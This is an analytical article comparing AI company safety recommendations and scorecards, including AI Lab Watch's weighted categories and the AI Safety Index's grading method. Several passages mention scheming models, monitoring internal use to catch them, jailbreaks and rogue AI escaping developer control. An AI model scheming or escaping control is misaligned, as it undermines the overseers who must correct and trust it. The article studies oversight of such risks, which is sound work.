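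Stein-Perlman opened by calling the post incomplete and said he mostly wouldn't justify the actions in it. He wrote that a good version would explain the problem behind each action, answer the obvious objections, and set out the drawbacks and which of them are worth accepting. Readers would need these to check his central claim, and without them the list is mainly the judgement of someone who had followed the companies closely.

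He also said that almost none of the content was original. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had inspired much of it. In his July 2023 reading list, *Ideas for AI labs*, Stein-Perlman had called the expert survey the best collection of ideas for companies, and fifteen months later he cited it as "an old list". The reading list also included Karnofsky's essay.

### Extreme security at short notice

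The most concrete item concerns the theft of model weights and code. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to be able to switch on extreme security quickly, meaning protection that would hold against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. He did not want them to work under it yet, because it is expensive and was not yet necessary. But he wanted them to have the ability before AI could massively accelerate AI research, since anyone who stole such a model could use it to build better ones. He thought AI like that could plausibly appear as early as 2027, so companies should plan to be ready before then.

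In a footnote he gave example figures for being ready. The company should be able to implement extreme security within about three months. This should cost no more than about $10 billion up front and another $10 billion a year to run, and it should slow research by no more than 75%. These figures are upper limits on what he considered reasonable, not estimates of what extreme security would actually require. A company that could reach extreme security only by almost stopping its research would not count as having the option.

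At the ceiling, the first year would cost $20 billion. That is a third of the $60 billion at which Fortune reported Anthropic's valuation in February 2025. A company whose research slows by 75% makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in three months. If a rival keeps going at the company's old pace, it gains three quarters of a month every month, so a lead of *L* months disappears after

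$$t = \frac{L}{0.75} = \frac{4L}{3}$$

months. A company that starts six months ahead would lose its lead after eight. But if a rival steals the weights, most of the lead is gone overnight, so the slowdown can still be worth it if theft is likely enough and harmful enough. Stein-Perlman gave no probability for theft.

The figures also cover only the cost of switching extreme security on, not the cost of preparing for it. He wanted companies to start preparing straight away, beginning with the slow physical work, such as building or refitting data centres, because AI should later be able to help with much of the security work. He did not estimate what this preparation would cost, so even the best-specified item on the list lacks the figure needed to judge whether acting alone is worth the cost.

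Stein-Perlman considered a less demanding alternative, a promise not to create a very dangerous model until its weights are secure, but found it insufficient. A company that had made the promise without refitting its data centres would have to break it or stop while less scrupulous rivals moved ahead. He left research secrets out of the requirement, partly because protecting them that strictly would make it hard for staff to talk to outsiders, which might harm their thinking.

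An outsider could check some of these items, such as whether a company has a security roadmap and whether it has published a summary by the people it hired to try to break in. The policy item is harder to check. Under it, companies should inform policymakers about AI and not "get in the way of good policy". A company that lobbies against a safety bill will say that the bill is bad policy, and Stein-Perlman gave no test for deciding who is right. He admitted that some of his items amount to telling companies to do good things in some area.

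### The remaining items

For scheming, he recommended that companies test whether their models have the abilities it requires, and have monitoring of internal use ready by the time they do. He thought a company that catches a model scheming should tell everyone, pause deployment or at least tighten restrictions, and use the case to improve safety. To prevent misuse, he recommended that companies publish the results of their capability tests, give outside evaluators good access, and offer potentially dangerous models only through a monitored API or something similar.

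Some items need little engineering. Leaders should describe a plausible worst outcome from AI and say how likely they think it is. Staff should be free to discuss their views on the risks in public, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The company should publish safety research that could help its rivals build safer models, and give outside researchers deeper access to the models it sells. Stein-Perlman chose not to recommend that responsible companies make whistleblowing to outsiders easier, because some ways of doing this have significant drawbacks and the benefit is smaller at a responsible company. This reasoning is weak because outsiders often can't tell which companies are responsible until an insider speaks up.

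Preparing for a pause appears only in a long footnote of lesser or more speculative actions, along with advice not to publish research that makes models more capable. His main list does not include developing AI more slowly. Leaving that out fits the condition of acting alone, but the list also lacks Karnofsky's advice to avoid acceleration.

### A plan for AGI

Stein-Perlman wanted each company to have a plan for what it would do after building AGI, by which he meant AI that can make top human scientists obsolete. He first rejected a popular plan to solve AI safety completely and then hand control to some democratic process. Solving safety will probably take years longer than making superintelligence possible, and somebody else is likely to build superintelligence unsafely in the meantime.

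The best plan he had heard, largely Greenblatt's, was for the company to stop for a while at roughly the level of the best human experts. It would work on making AIs of that level trustworthy enough that people could safely defer to them on hard questions, including what to do about AI. He assumed this would take 5 to 10 years after AGI. To get that time, the company would inform the US government and convince it to prevent anyone from building wildly superintelligent AI in the meantime. The company would also use its AGI to make the ban easier to enforce and more attractive to others.

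A company can't carry out this plan without the US government, which would have to agree to it and then hold back every other developer, including those abroad, for most of a decade. Stein-Perlman said that a company needs a playbook that also covers what to do if its assumptions fail, but he didn't write that part. In September 2026 the assumption of government help looked doubtful. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, counted pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and described a White House that did not want the US to lose its edge over China.

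### Bowman's checklist

*The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) sets out what Anthropic or a similar company would need to achieve in three stages of AI development. Samuel Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic when he wrote it. In the first stage, AI cannot yet replace people in every job they can do remotely. In the second, it is starting to, and it does much of the safety research. In the third, it is broadly superhuman. Bowman left the third stage's checklist empty because he hoped that governments and other institutions would be making the major decisions by then. He stressed that nothing in the document was a firm commitment by Anthropic.

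Stein-Perlman treats competitiveness as something a company gives up for safety, whereas Bowman made staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority of the first stage, because he thought that safety research depends on access to the most advanced models. He made this priority subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding. Those constraints are the important part, because a company could use his reasoning to excuse almost any amount of racing.

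In the comments, Greenblatt objected that Bowman had reserved protection against the most capable states for later models. Greenblatt wanted it once AI makes researchers more than five times as productive. He also found no clear plan for the eventual outcome, and preferred a delay of perhaps five years or more before anyone builds wildly superhuman AI. Stein-Perlman's list takes these positions too, but Greenblatt inspired it, so the two count as roughly one opinion. Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic's board could serve as an independent check, because he expected the company's leaders to control it in practice.

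Bowman proposed a good test for safety frameworks, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing fears about AGI. Suppose another developer copies Anthropic's policy and puts someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, that developer will still behave safely or will fail publicly. Few items on these lists would pass, since so many depend on the company wanting to do them well.

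In a 2025 follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Bowman was less hopeful about the goal that, before handing important work to AI, companies would understand alignment well enough to know whether their training had worked. He thought they were unlikely to reach that understanding in time, and even less likely to know that they had reached it.

### Company lists in 2026

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included two separate lists, one of what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The examples below come from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

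| When AI can… | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or improve them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts whom a team needs to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security at about level 4 on RAND's scale |
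| Automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields, including AI | Run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development, and publish externally reviewed risk reports | Make the same argument for state-backed users and for insiders up to the chief executive, again with security at about level 4 |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row, though it can't guarantee this. It makes no such promise for the other two rows, and says it cannot commit unilaterally to everything in the last column. It has promised to follow the recommendations where it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

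The research organisation RAND ranks security from level 1 to level 5. In 2024 Stein-Perlman, an unpaid outsider, thought that level 5 was enough for the time being for a company acting alone, but would probably be too weak once AI could massively accelerate research. In 2026 Anthropic recommended roughly level 4 for the whole industry at about that point, but added that the right level depends on the strongest attackers outside an industry-wide safety regime.

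Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) why he thought the old version was too demanding. Its requirements for more capable models implied security against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing that security within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He also quoted RAND's judgement that security level 5 "is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

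This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Stein-Perlman was willing to accept a 75% slowdown, which is close to what Karnofsky said extreme security would require. They disagree about whether a company should accept such a slowdown when its rivals do not. Karnofsky thinks it generally shouldn't, partly because of what he calls the grey zone, a long period in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that stopped work on such evidence would look as if it were raising a false alarm.

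He also worries that very demanding rules discourage honesty. If a company must stop work once it declares a model dangerous, everyone there has a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure at Anthropic, though he doesn't believe it led to unreasonable decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, treats this as one of the two main justifications for the change. The other is that a company that slows down alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. The worry about honesty is real, but letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold could also address it. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably judge such questions for the whole industry.

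Karnofsky thinks the best targets are ambitious but achievable. His main example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons without something like the policy. He is an insider, but his judgement is plausible. The new policy requires the company to publish risk reports and a safety roadmap, but he concedes that it doesn't force the company to make either one good. That is a serious weakness by Bowman's test, and Karnofsky relies on outsiders to compare companies' reports and put pressure on the companies with the worst ones. The Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to reverse part of the change.

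Karnofsky had already argued for non-binding commitments in 2023, so his views have changed less than the dispute over the new policy suggests. But he has changed his mind about how much priority security work should give to protecting model weights. He still considers protecting them extremely important, but he now has a better sense of how hard it is and worries that Anthropic neglected duller measures that would help against many kinds of attack.

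Later in 2026, people at the companies began to ask for measures to pace AI development, which Stein-Perlman had left out of his main list. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. Karnofsky had asked for less acceleration three and a half years earlier, but he wanted each company to show restraint on its own. He had also advised companies against seeking more attention from governments, whose help the new proposals need.

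In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Most of the first three would have been familiar to readers of the earlier lists. A speed limit set by law is a much larger demand, and no company can meet it alone. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

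Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be writing these rules. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position would suit the leader best. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, though, because people at competing companies also signed the July statement, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

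## AI Lab Watch: one researcher's criteria and weights

Unlike a list of recommendations, a scorecard with a total has to set how much each item matters, such as how much good security counts relative to good published research. For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman alone chose the criteria, set the weights, looked for the evidence and awarded the marks. Anyone who disagrees with his weights can recalculate the totals, though the weights have surprisingly little effect on which company comes first.

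### Launch, relaunch and last update

Stein-Perlman launched the site on 30 April 2024. He had compared companies before, as one of the nine people who produced the 2023 rapid review in which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked six companies' policies against the UK government's list. This time he worked alone, apart from help with web development. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* he asked for collaborators and for an institution to host the project, and said feedback would determine whether he kept spending most of his time on it or mostly dropped it.

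When a reader asked what the project was for, the researcher replied that he had originally wanted to get attention, but had realised weeks earlier that he was not on track to get it. He said a scorecard designed for attention would have more widely acceptable criteria, with better justifications and less focus on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). A credible organisation would run or endorse it, and recognised experts would do the scoring. He expected someone else to build one soon, and the AI Safety Index, which had a panel of experts, appeared that December.

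On 26 May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one. He redid the content from scratch, and Lightcone, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, designed the site. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* he also announced a sister site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which examined companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was examining these tests.

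He stopped maintaining the scorecard after updating the scores on 15 September 2025. His blog stopped at about the same time. The latest of the twenty posts in a newsletter directory's listing, Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, is from that month. The scores predate everything the companies did in 2026, including Anthropic's rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Falling out of date like this is a weakness of a scorecard that depends on one unpaid person.

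### From activities to dangers

The 2024 categories included risk assessment, training, deployment, security, internal governance, the company's alignment programme, and scalable alignment, which means methods that should keep working when models become more capable than the people supervising them. Most of these categories cover things a company does anyway, such as training or releasing a model.

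The 2025 version has seven categories, most based on a danger or on something that would reduce it. Many of their criteria also appear in the list of recommendations Stein-Perlman posted in October 2024.

| Category | Weight | What a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Test whether models have dangerous capabilities or are close to having them, and prepare to check whether models will behave well when the stakes are high |
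| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for scheming models, especially in internal deployment; if it can't reliably prevent scheming, prepare to catch some schemers and to use suspect models safely |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | Research extreme risks, publish the results, and help outside researchers with deep access to models and with mentoring |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse through an API, once models could enable it |
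| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect weights and code from the most capable attackers by the time AI massively boosts research |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | Share information on incidents, risks and capabilities, but hold back some research on making models more capable |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous capabilities appearing soon and for safety being difficult |

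According to AI Lab Watch (2025), the weights reflect both how important something currently is for safety and how much the criteria can reveal about it, so a low weight is ambiguous. Stein-Perlman may have given planning only 6% because he thought plans mattered less than tests, or because an outsider can't easily tell a good plan from a well-written one. A reader who considers planning more important than he does would need to know which reason applies to decide how far to raise the weight.

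Internal governance no longer has its own category. None of the seven category descriptions clearly covers a company's legal form or its board's independence, which make up much of Karnofsky's advice.

### How a criterion turns into points

Each category's points are divided among several criteria. One criterion from 2024 was that a company should give some third parties access to its models to test for dangerous capabilities. A reader pointed to a news report that only DeepMind had given pre-release access to the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Stein-Perlman replied that DeepMind shouldn't get too much credit, because it seemed to have shared only a version with safety training and filters in place. If testers can't get past a model's refusals, they learn little about what it could do for someone who gets past them.

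To see how such a judgement affects the total, suppose that this criterion made up a tenth of the risk assessment category and that a company got half marks for it. (Both numbers are invented.) The company would gain 5 percentage points in the category. Since risk assessment has 27% of the weight, its total would rise by 0.27 × 5 = 1.35 points. In general,

$$T = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad s_i = \sum_j v_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

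where *x*<sub>ij</sub> is the company's mark out of 100 on criterion *j* of category *i*, *v*<sub>ij</sub> is that criterion's share of the category, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the category score, *w*<sub>i</sub> is the category's weight and *T* is the total.

How points are divided within a category can matter as much as the weights between categories. In 2024, Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, looked at the points for internal governance. As he read them, 20% were for not using non-disparagement agreements, which stop former employees from criticising a company, and 30% were for whistleblower policies. He noted that California law already gives whistleblowers many protections. There were no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, although the expert survey, which Stein-Perlman had recommended the year before, covered similar structures.

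The marks were based on public information, so a company could lose points by not disclosing something it did well. Stein-Perlman tried to fill some of the gaps by publishing *Questions for labs*. Many of the questions were about safety practices that he had found no public information on and thought the company should explain. He was harsher about companies that broke commitments, left them ambiguous, or took credit when it was very unclear that they deserved it.

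In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies commitments*, he also argued that when a company identifies a good action, it should generally announce that it is taking it, and demonstrate this where relevant, partly because an announcement makes the company more likely to follow through. This is a reasonable defence of grading on public evidence, but it applies better to some practices than others. A company can publish the results of a capability test with little downside, whereas a detailed account of its defences against theft might help someone get past them.

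### What earned marks for risk assessment

Risk assessment has the largest weight, and Stein-Perlman gives more guidance on it than on most other categories. In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* he recommends that companies publish their results, ideally with enough detail for others to run the same tests and compare scores. But tests may contain dangerous information, especially if they are about weapons, and published answers may end up in the training data of future models, which would make the tests unreliable. In such cases he suggests sharing the tests privately with other companies, governments and outside evaluators, and perhaps publishing a small, partly random sample with transcripts. For experiments with human participants, he says a company should describe its methods well enough for a third party to basically repeat the study.

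He also proposes checking elicitation by having the team that runs the specialised tests run a well-known general benchmark, such as SWE-bench, a set of software tasks. If the team scores well there, it is probably using the model well, and its low scores on dangerous tasks are more believable.

The companies' actual reports were much less informative than this, and Stein-Perlman titled his critique *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. DeepMind did not state its thresholds for danger or exactly what would change its mind. Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It reported that, on one set of network challenges, the model solved the only easy one and one of three medium ones. On another set, which Anthropic also treated as a key indicator, it wrote only that the model generally did better than its predecessor,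 which had already passed two out of three. Stein-Perlman found the reasoning very unclear. Yet Anthropic had the highest risk assessment score of any company on his site, 44%, so even the leading practice in this category fell well short of what he was asking for.

### The scores of July and September 2025

The table gives the three leading companies' category scores as of 13 July 2025, followed by Anthropic's final scores from 15 September. The last column shows those scores multiplied by the weights.

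| Category | Weight | Anthropic, July | DeepMind, July | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, September | Points in Anthropic's final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44 | 29 | 32 | 44 | 11.9 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68 | 56 | 37 | 70 | 9.8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.4 |
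| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35 | 13 | 32 | 35 | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14 | 26 | 0 | 14 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | 100% | **27** | **21** | **17** | **28** | **28.2** |

In September DeepMind had 20% and OpenAI 18%. Of the other four companies, Meta had 5% in July, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

Over three quarters of Anthropic's final score comes from risk assessment and safety research, which together have 41% of the weight. Scheming prevention, misuse prevention and extreme security have 45% of the weight but contribute less than 3 points, because Anthropic, like every other lab, scored close to zero on most of their criteria.

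A category's weight is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the ranking. Stein-Perlman gave scheming prevention the second-largest weight on the site, 21%, but in July the seven companies' scores for it ran only from 2 to 8. The category could therefore separate two companies' totals by at most 0.21 × 6 = 1.3 points. Scores for sharing information about incidents and risks ran from 0 to 35, so that category could separate two totals by 2.8 points with a weight of only 8%.

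Scheming prevention hardly affected a company's rank, but its weight matters more if the company uses the scorecard to decide what to improve, because that category offers the most points to gain. Anthropic's final total, for example, was about 72 points short of full marks, and about 20 of the missing points were for scheming prevention and another 15 for risk assessment.

### Changing the weights

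Soon after the launch, a reader asked for a way to change the weights, and Stein-Perlman said he would make a simple spreadsheet. One good reason to want this was that people who worry about existential risk from AI are often accused of preferring Anthropic because they have friends there. A commenter who welcomed the site thought the accusation had some merit, since many of these people could not explain in detail how Anthropic differed from OpenAI. In *Akash's Shortform*, Akash suspected that the site was received warmly partly because it did not really threaten the companies' interests, especially those of Anthropic, which was winning and was the current favourite of senior people in AI safety.

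AI Lab Watch's weights give Anthropic little advantage over equal weights. With the seven categories weighted equally, the July totals are 25.6% for Anthropic, 20.1% for DeepMind and 15.4% for OpenAI. The September scores also keep the same order under equal weights, with Anthropic at 26.3%.

DeepMind can still come first if the weights are lopsided enough. In July it scored higher than Anthropic on scheming prevention, extreme security and planning, by an average of 6.33 points. Anthropic scored higher in the other four categories, by an average of 14.25. Let *W* be the combined weight of DeepMind's three stronger categories, divided equally among them, and divide the remaining weight equally among the other four. The two companies tie when

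$$6.33\,W = 14.25\,(1 - W)$$

which gives *W* ≈ 0.69. On the September scores the figure is about 0.73. These three categories have 39% of the weight on the site, so DeepMind overtakes Anthropic only if their share nearly doubles.

The equal division within each group affects this result. DeepMind's largest lead over Anthropic in July was in planning, where it scored 26% to Anthropic's 14%. If planning's weight rose and the other six categories' weights shrank in proportion, the two companies would tie when planning reached about 39% of the total, over six times its weight on the site. Few people would choose that weight, though someone who thinks the main problem is that companies are building AGI without a plan might defend it.

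DeepMind's second place is much less secure. In July, OpenAI scored 32% for sharing risk information and DeepMind scored 13%. Raising that category's weight from 8% to about 23%, again with the others shrinking in proportion, would have tied the two companies. A reasonable person could prefer those weights. By September, the companies were only two points apart.

Anthropic would also have kept its lead despite large errors in the marks. It led by about 8 points in September, and its risk assessment score would have had to be about 14% instead of 44% to erase that lead. But changing the weights and marks doesn't test the choice of categories. A scorecard that graded lobbying or the independence of boards might rank the companies differently. If Stein-Perlman's circle made him too kind to Anthropic, the bias is more likely to be in his choice of what to grade.

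### What critics said at the launch

Hendrycks made the most detailed criticisms. He thought the original scorecard was fixated on rogue AI, meaning AI that escapes its developers' control. The site's stated focus was extreme risks, but its criteria for risk assessment seemed to him to give biological weapons less priority than scheming. He wanted the site to be described openly as treating loss of control as the main danger, not as a comprehensive safety tracker. He also doubted that it was well designed for tracking that danger. For rogue AI, he would put half the priority on precautions during training, when a model might already escape, and look closely at companies' plans for automated AI research.

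Stein-Perlman thanked him for the feedback but said he disagreed on some of the facts. The later version partly addresses the criticism. Stein-Perlman says on its home page that he worries about future powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe, and the security category depends on when AI will massively boost research. But scheming prevention still has nearly twice the weight of misuse prevention. Someone who thinks terrorists using chatbots are the more urgent danger would have reason to change those weights, though the scores are so low that this would barely affect the ranking.

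Hendrycks objected that AI Lab Watch triple-counted work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check themselves). The training category gave a company twice as many points for having someone work on it as for red teaming, and related work also earned points under scalable alignment and under the alignment programme. The company did not have to use the technique on the models it released. He added that developers could easily describe work towards superintelligence as scalable oversight and earn safety points for it.

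He also objected to the statement that companies other than the leaders published basically no alignment research, because Meta had dozens of papers that it called alignment research. He suspected those papers were really about capabilities, but said the site needed a clear rule for telling the two kinds of research apart. In the new version, Meta has 28% for boosting safety research, its only score above 2%.

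### Credit for promises

Hendrycks complained that the training category gave many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. He called this "lipservice". Elsewhere he thought the site gave commitments too little credit. All the companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would assess risks before deployment, and he believed they were doing so. Microsoft's 1% for risk assessment therefore surprised him.

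A few days later Hendrycks said the scorecard ignored a huge commitment, OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, for example, that amount would be only 1.25% of what the company had by July 2027. Hendrycks replied that he had heard from staff that employees outside the team complained it had too much computing power, and that people on the team treated this computing power as a real strategic asset.

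Both could have been right about the promise as it stood in early May 2024. But OpenAI disbanded the team soon afterwards, and another reader asked whether the company's score for its alignment programme should drop to zero. The episode supports Hendrycks's general rule against counting promises more than the exception he wanted to make. It also suggests that whoever maintains a scorecard should be able to remove points quickly, which is hard for one person to guarantee.

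### Security that outsiders can't see

The original security scores seemed backward to Hendrycks because startups such as Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than large technology companies, which have spent years protecting other people's data. He thought Google had better security than either startup. Stein-Perlman shared this impression and said that objective criteria based on public information could hardly capture the quality of a company's security. He had put disclaimers about this in several places, he said, and would be extremely interested in better criteria.

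As an example, Hendrycks said that Google reliably used physical security keys for logging in, while some other places did not. He admitted that it was unclear what a good checklist would look like. The critic and the author agreed about which company was more secure, but neither could turn that knowledge into a criterion.

The 2025 version is narrower and grades how well a company is preparing for attacks by the most capable states. DeepMind is now ahead of Anthropic, but only by 5% to 3%, and the other five companies had zero in July. Companies had little guidance to work from at the time. RAND had described this level of protection, its level 5, in a 2024 report, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first revision of a dedicated standard, did not come out until May 2026. A company could still have started on the slow physical work in 2025, as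 Stein-Perlman wanted. The scores are more useful as a sign that no company had got far than as a comparison between companies.

### Safeguards that a company doesn't need yet

Another objection, from someone who had given feedback on the site before the launch, was that a company would lose points for releasing the weights of a harmless model, even if it had an excellent policy for deciding when to stop releasing weights. One deployment criterion seemed to allow such releases. It said that a company should release its most powerful models only privately, through an API or similar means, or at least name a risk assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. But other deployment criteria required safeguards such as know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies who its users are, and nobody can consistently impose these checks on people who have downloaded the weights.

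The commenter also thought that many of these safeguards were not worthwhile for the models of 2024, which posed little risk, and that publishing the weights of a model like Meta's Llama 3 was probably good if part of a sound overall policy. In the commenter's view, companies should instead be judged on whether they had a credible plan to introduce the safeguards when models became dangerous.

Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw, though he didn't think fixing it would change any company's score. He suggested letting a company meet the criterion on customer checks either by using the checks or by showing that it was prepared to use them and naming a threshold of capability or risk, not set too high, at which it would start.

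Hendrycks's objection applies to the rewritten criterion, because a company can now earn points with a promise. The commenter also saw this problem, and thought that for security in particular, statements about future capacity should earn no points. He or she could not think of a fully convincing demonstration, although a server that withstood attacks by well-funded professional testers would be fairly good evidence for part of it.

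The 2025 scorecard mostly grades companies on preparation, which is the subject of four of its seven categories and 72% of the weight. This is fairer to a company whose models are not yet dangerous, but it makes grading harder, because an outsider has to judge whether preparations that nobody has used would work. The low scores suggest that Stein-Perlman gave little credit for good intentions.

### What else readers wanted graded

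Hendrycks wanted AI Lab Watch to score companies on how they behave towards legislation. His organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, and had found some companies much more hostile to it than others. He thought this might reveal more about a company than most of the criteria did. Stein-Perlman said he would link to a good account of companies' policy advocacy, and maybe defer to it, if one existed. In September 2025 he published his own account, which found that every US frontier developer opposed strong regulation to some degree. He never made advocacy a category, and it would have been as hard to grade as his recommendation on good policy.

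A reader called Linch made a broader criticism. The site ranked Anthropic and OpenAI as the least bad companies based on their practices, but their incentives might be worse than those of a large technology company that gets only part of its revenue from AI. Employees of Google DeepMind, for example, hold shares in Google's parent company, and at the time most of the variation in what they earned did not come from AI. A scorecard of practices doesn't measure incentives. Practices are easier to check and a company can change them sooner, but predicting how a company will behave under pressure requires knowing about both.

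Hendrycks concluded that the site was "a little too quirky and not ecumenical enough" to create social pressure on companies. Stein-Perlman had said much the same about its chances of getting attention. Other readers valued it for putting the facts in one place, which is useful whether or not they share his views on scheming.

### Words and numbers

Stein-Perlman wrote on the home page of the new version, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". He described the weights and the scores on particular criteria as largely judgement calls. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he said he didn't feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the site as a collection of information.

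Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers and seemed to emphasise them more than the information. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. Oliver Habryka, who did some of the design, said that without the numbers readers would face a huge amount of prose. He said they showed people where to look, usually where companies differed most or where a score was unusually high or low.

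That is a good argument for scoring each cell of the table, but a weaker one for giving a total. Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base percentages on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. A score of 100% would mean that a company fully did everything on Stein-Perlman's list. Lower totals don't have such a clear meaning, because companies can reach the same total in very different ways. In July 2025 xAI and Microsoft both had 3%, but xAI got most of its points for sharing information about risks, and Microsoft for safety research.

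## The AI Safety Index: grades from an expert panel

The AI Safety Index has the institutional backing and expert panel that AI Lab Watch lacked. The Future of Life Institute hopes to counteract commercial pressure by making companies' safety practices visible and comparable, and openly aims to create reputational pressure. The Index's reviewers work from much more published evidence than one unpaid person could collect. But outsiders can't see how the reviewers turn that evidence into grades, and the letter grades reported in headlines are less stable than they look.

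### How the institute produces the grades

The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators) covers how companies test their current flagship models, and who else tests them.
- **Current harms** (9) covers safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, serious incidents and, for the first time, military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4) covers companies' written safety policies, using SaferAI's indicators.
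- **Existential safety** (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people.
- **Governance and accountability** (4) has one indicator on a company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing.
- **Information sharing** (10) covers what companies publish about their models, which voluntary agreements they have joined, and how they behave towards legislation.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, research and news reports. In April they also sent the nine companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not.

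The staff compile the evidence into grading sheets that show what each company has done on each indicator. They add notes on relevant law, including a long explanation of Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary policies and may be following draft standards instead. Seven outside reviewers then grade the domains that match their expertise. Each gives every company one letter grade per domain, on the American scale where an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F 0.

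The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. If *g*<sub>rd</sub> is the grade from reviewer *r* in domain *d*, and *n*<sub>d</sub> reviewers graded that domain, a company's overall score is

$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r} g_{rd}\right)$$

Every domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so a reviewer can base a grade almost entirely on one of them. If a reviewer weighted them equally, each indicator on existential safety would make up 1/24 of the total and each one on information sharing 1/60.

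This freedom lets an expert decide that one terrible gap matters more than five good answers, which a weighted checklist like AI Lab Watch can't do. But nobody else can redo the calculation, so a reader who thinks whistleblowing matters less than legal structure can't find out what the governance grades would have been with different weights.

### Following outside testing from evidence to grade

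One indicator in the risk assessment domain covers whether independent experts could test a model before its release, and how independent they were. The sheet defines independence by the testers' affiliation, their freedom to choose methods, their access and their right to publish. The Future of Life Institute had found the following about each company's flagship model.

For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic named one outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The institute tested unreleased versions for cyber capabilities and signs of misalignment, and could read the model's full reasoning during the misalignment tests. Evaluators could publish their findings after Anthropic had reviewed and possibly redacted them. The sheet has no information on when the testing took place or on financial ties.

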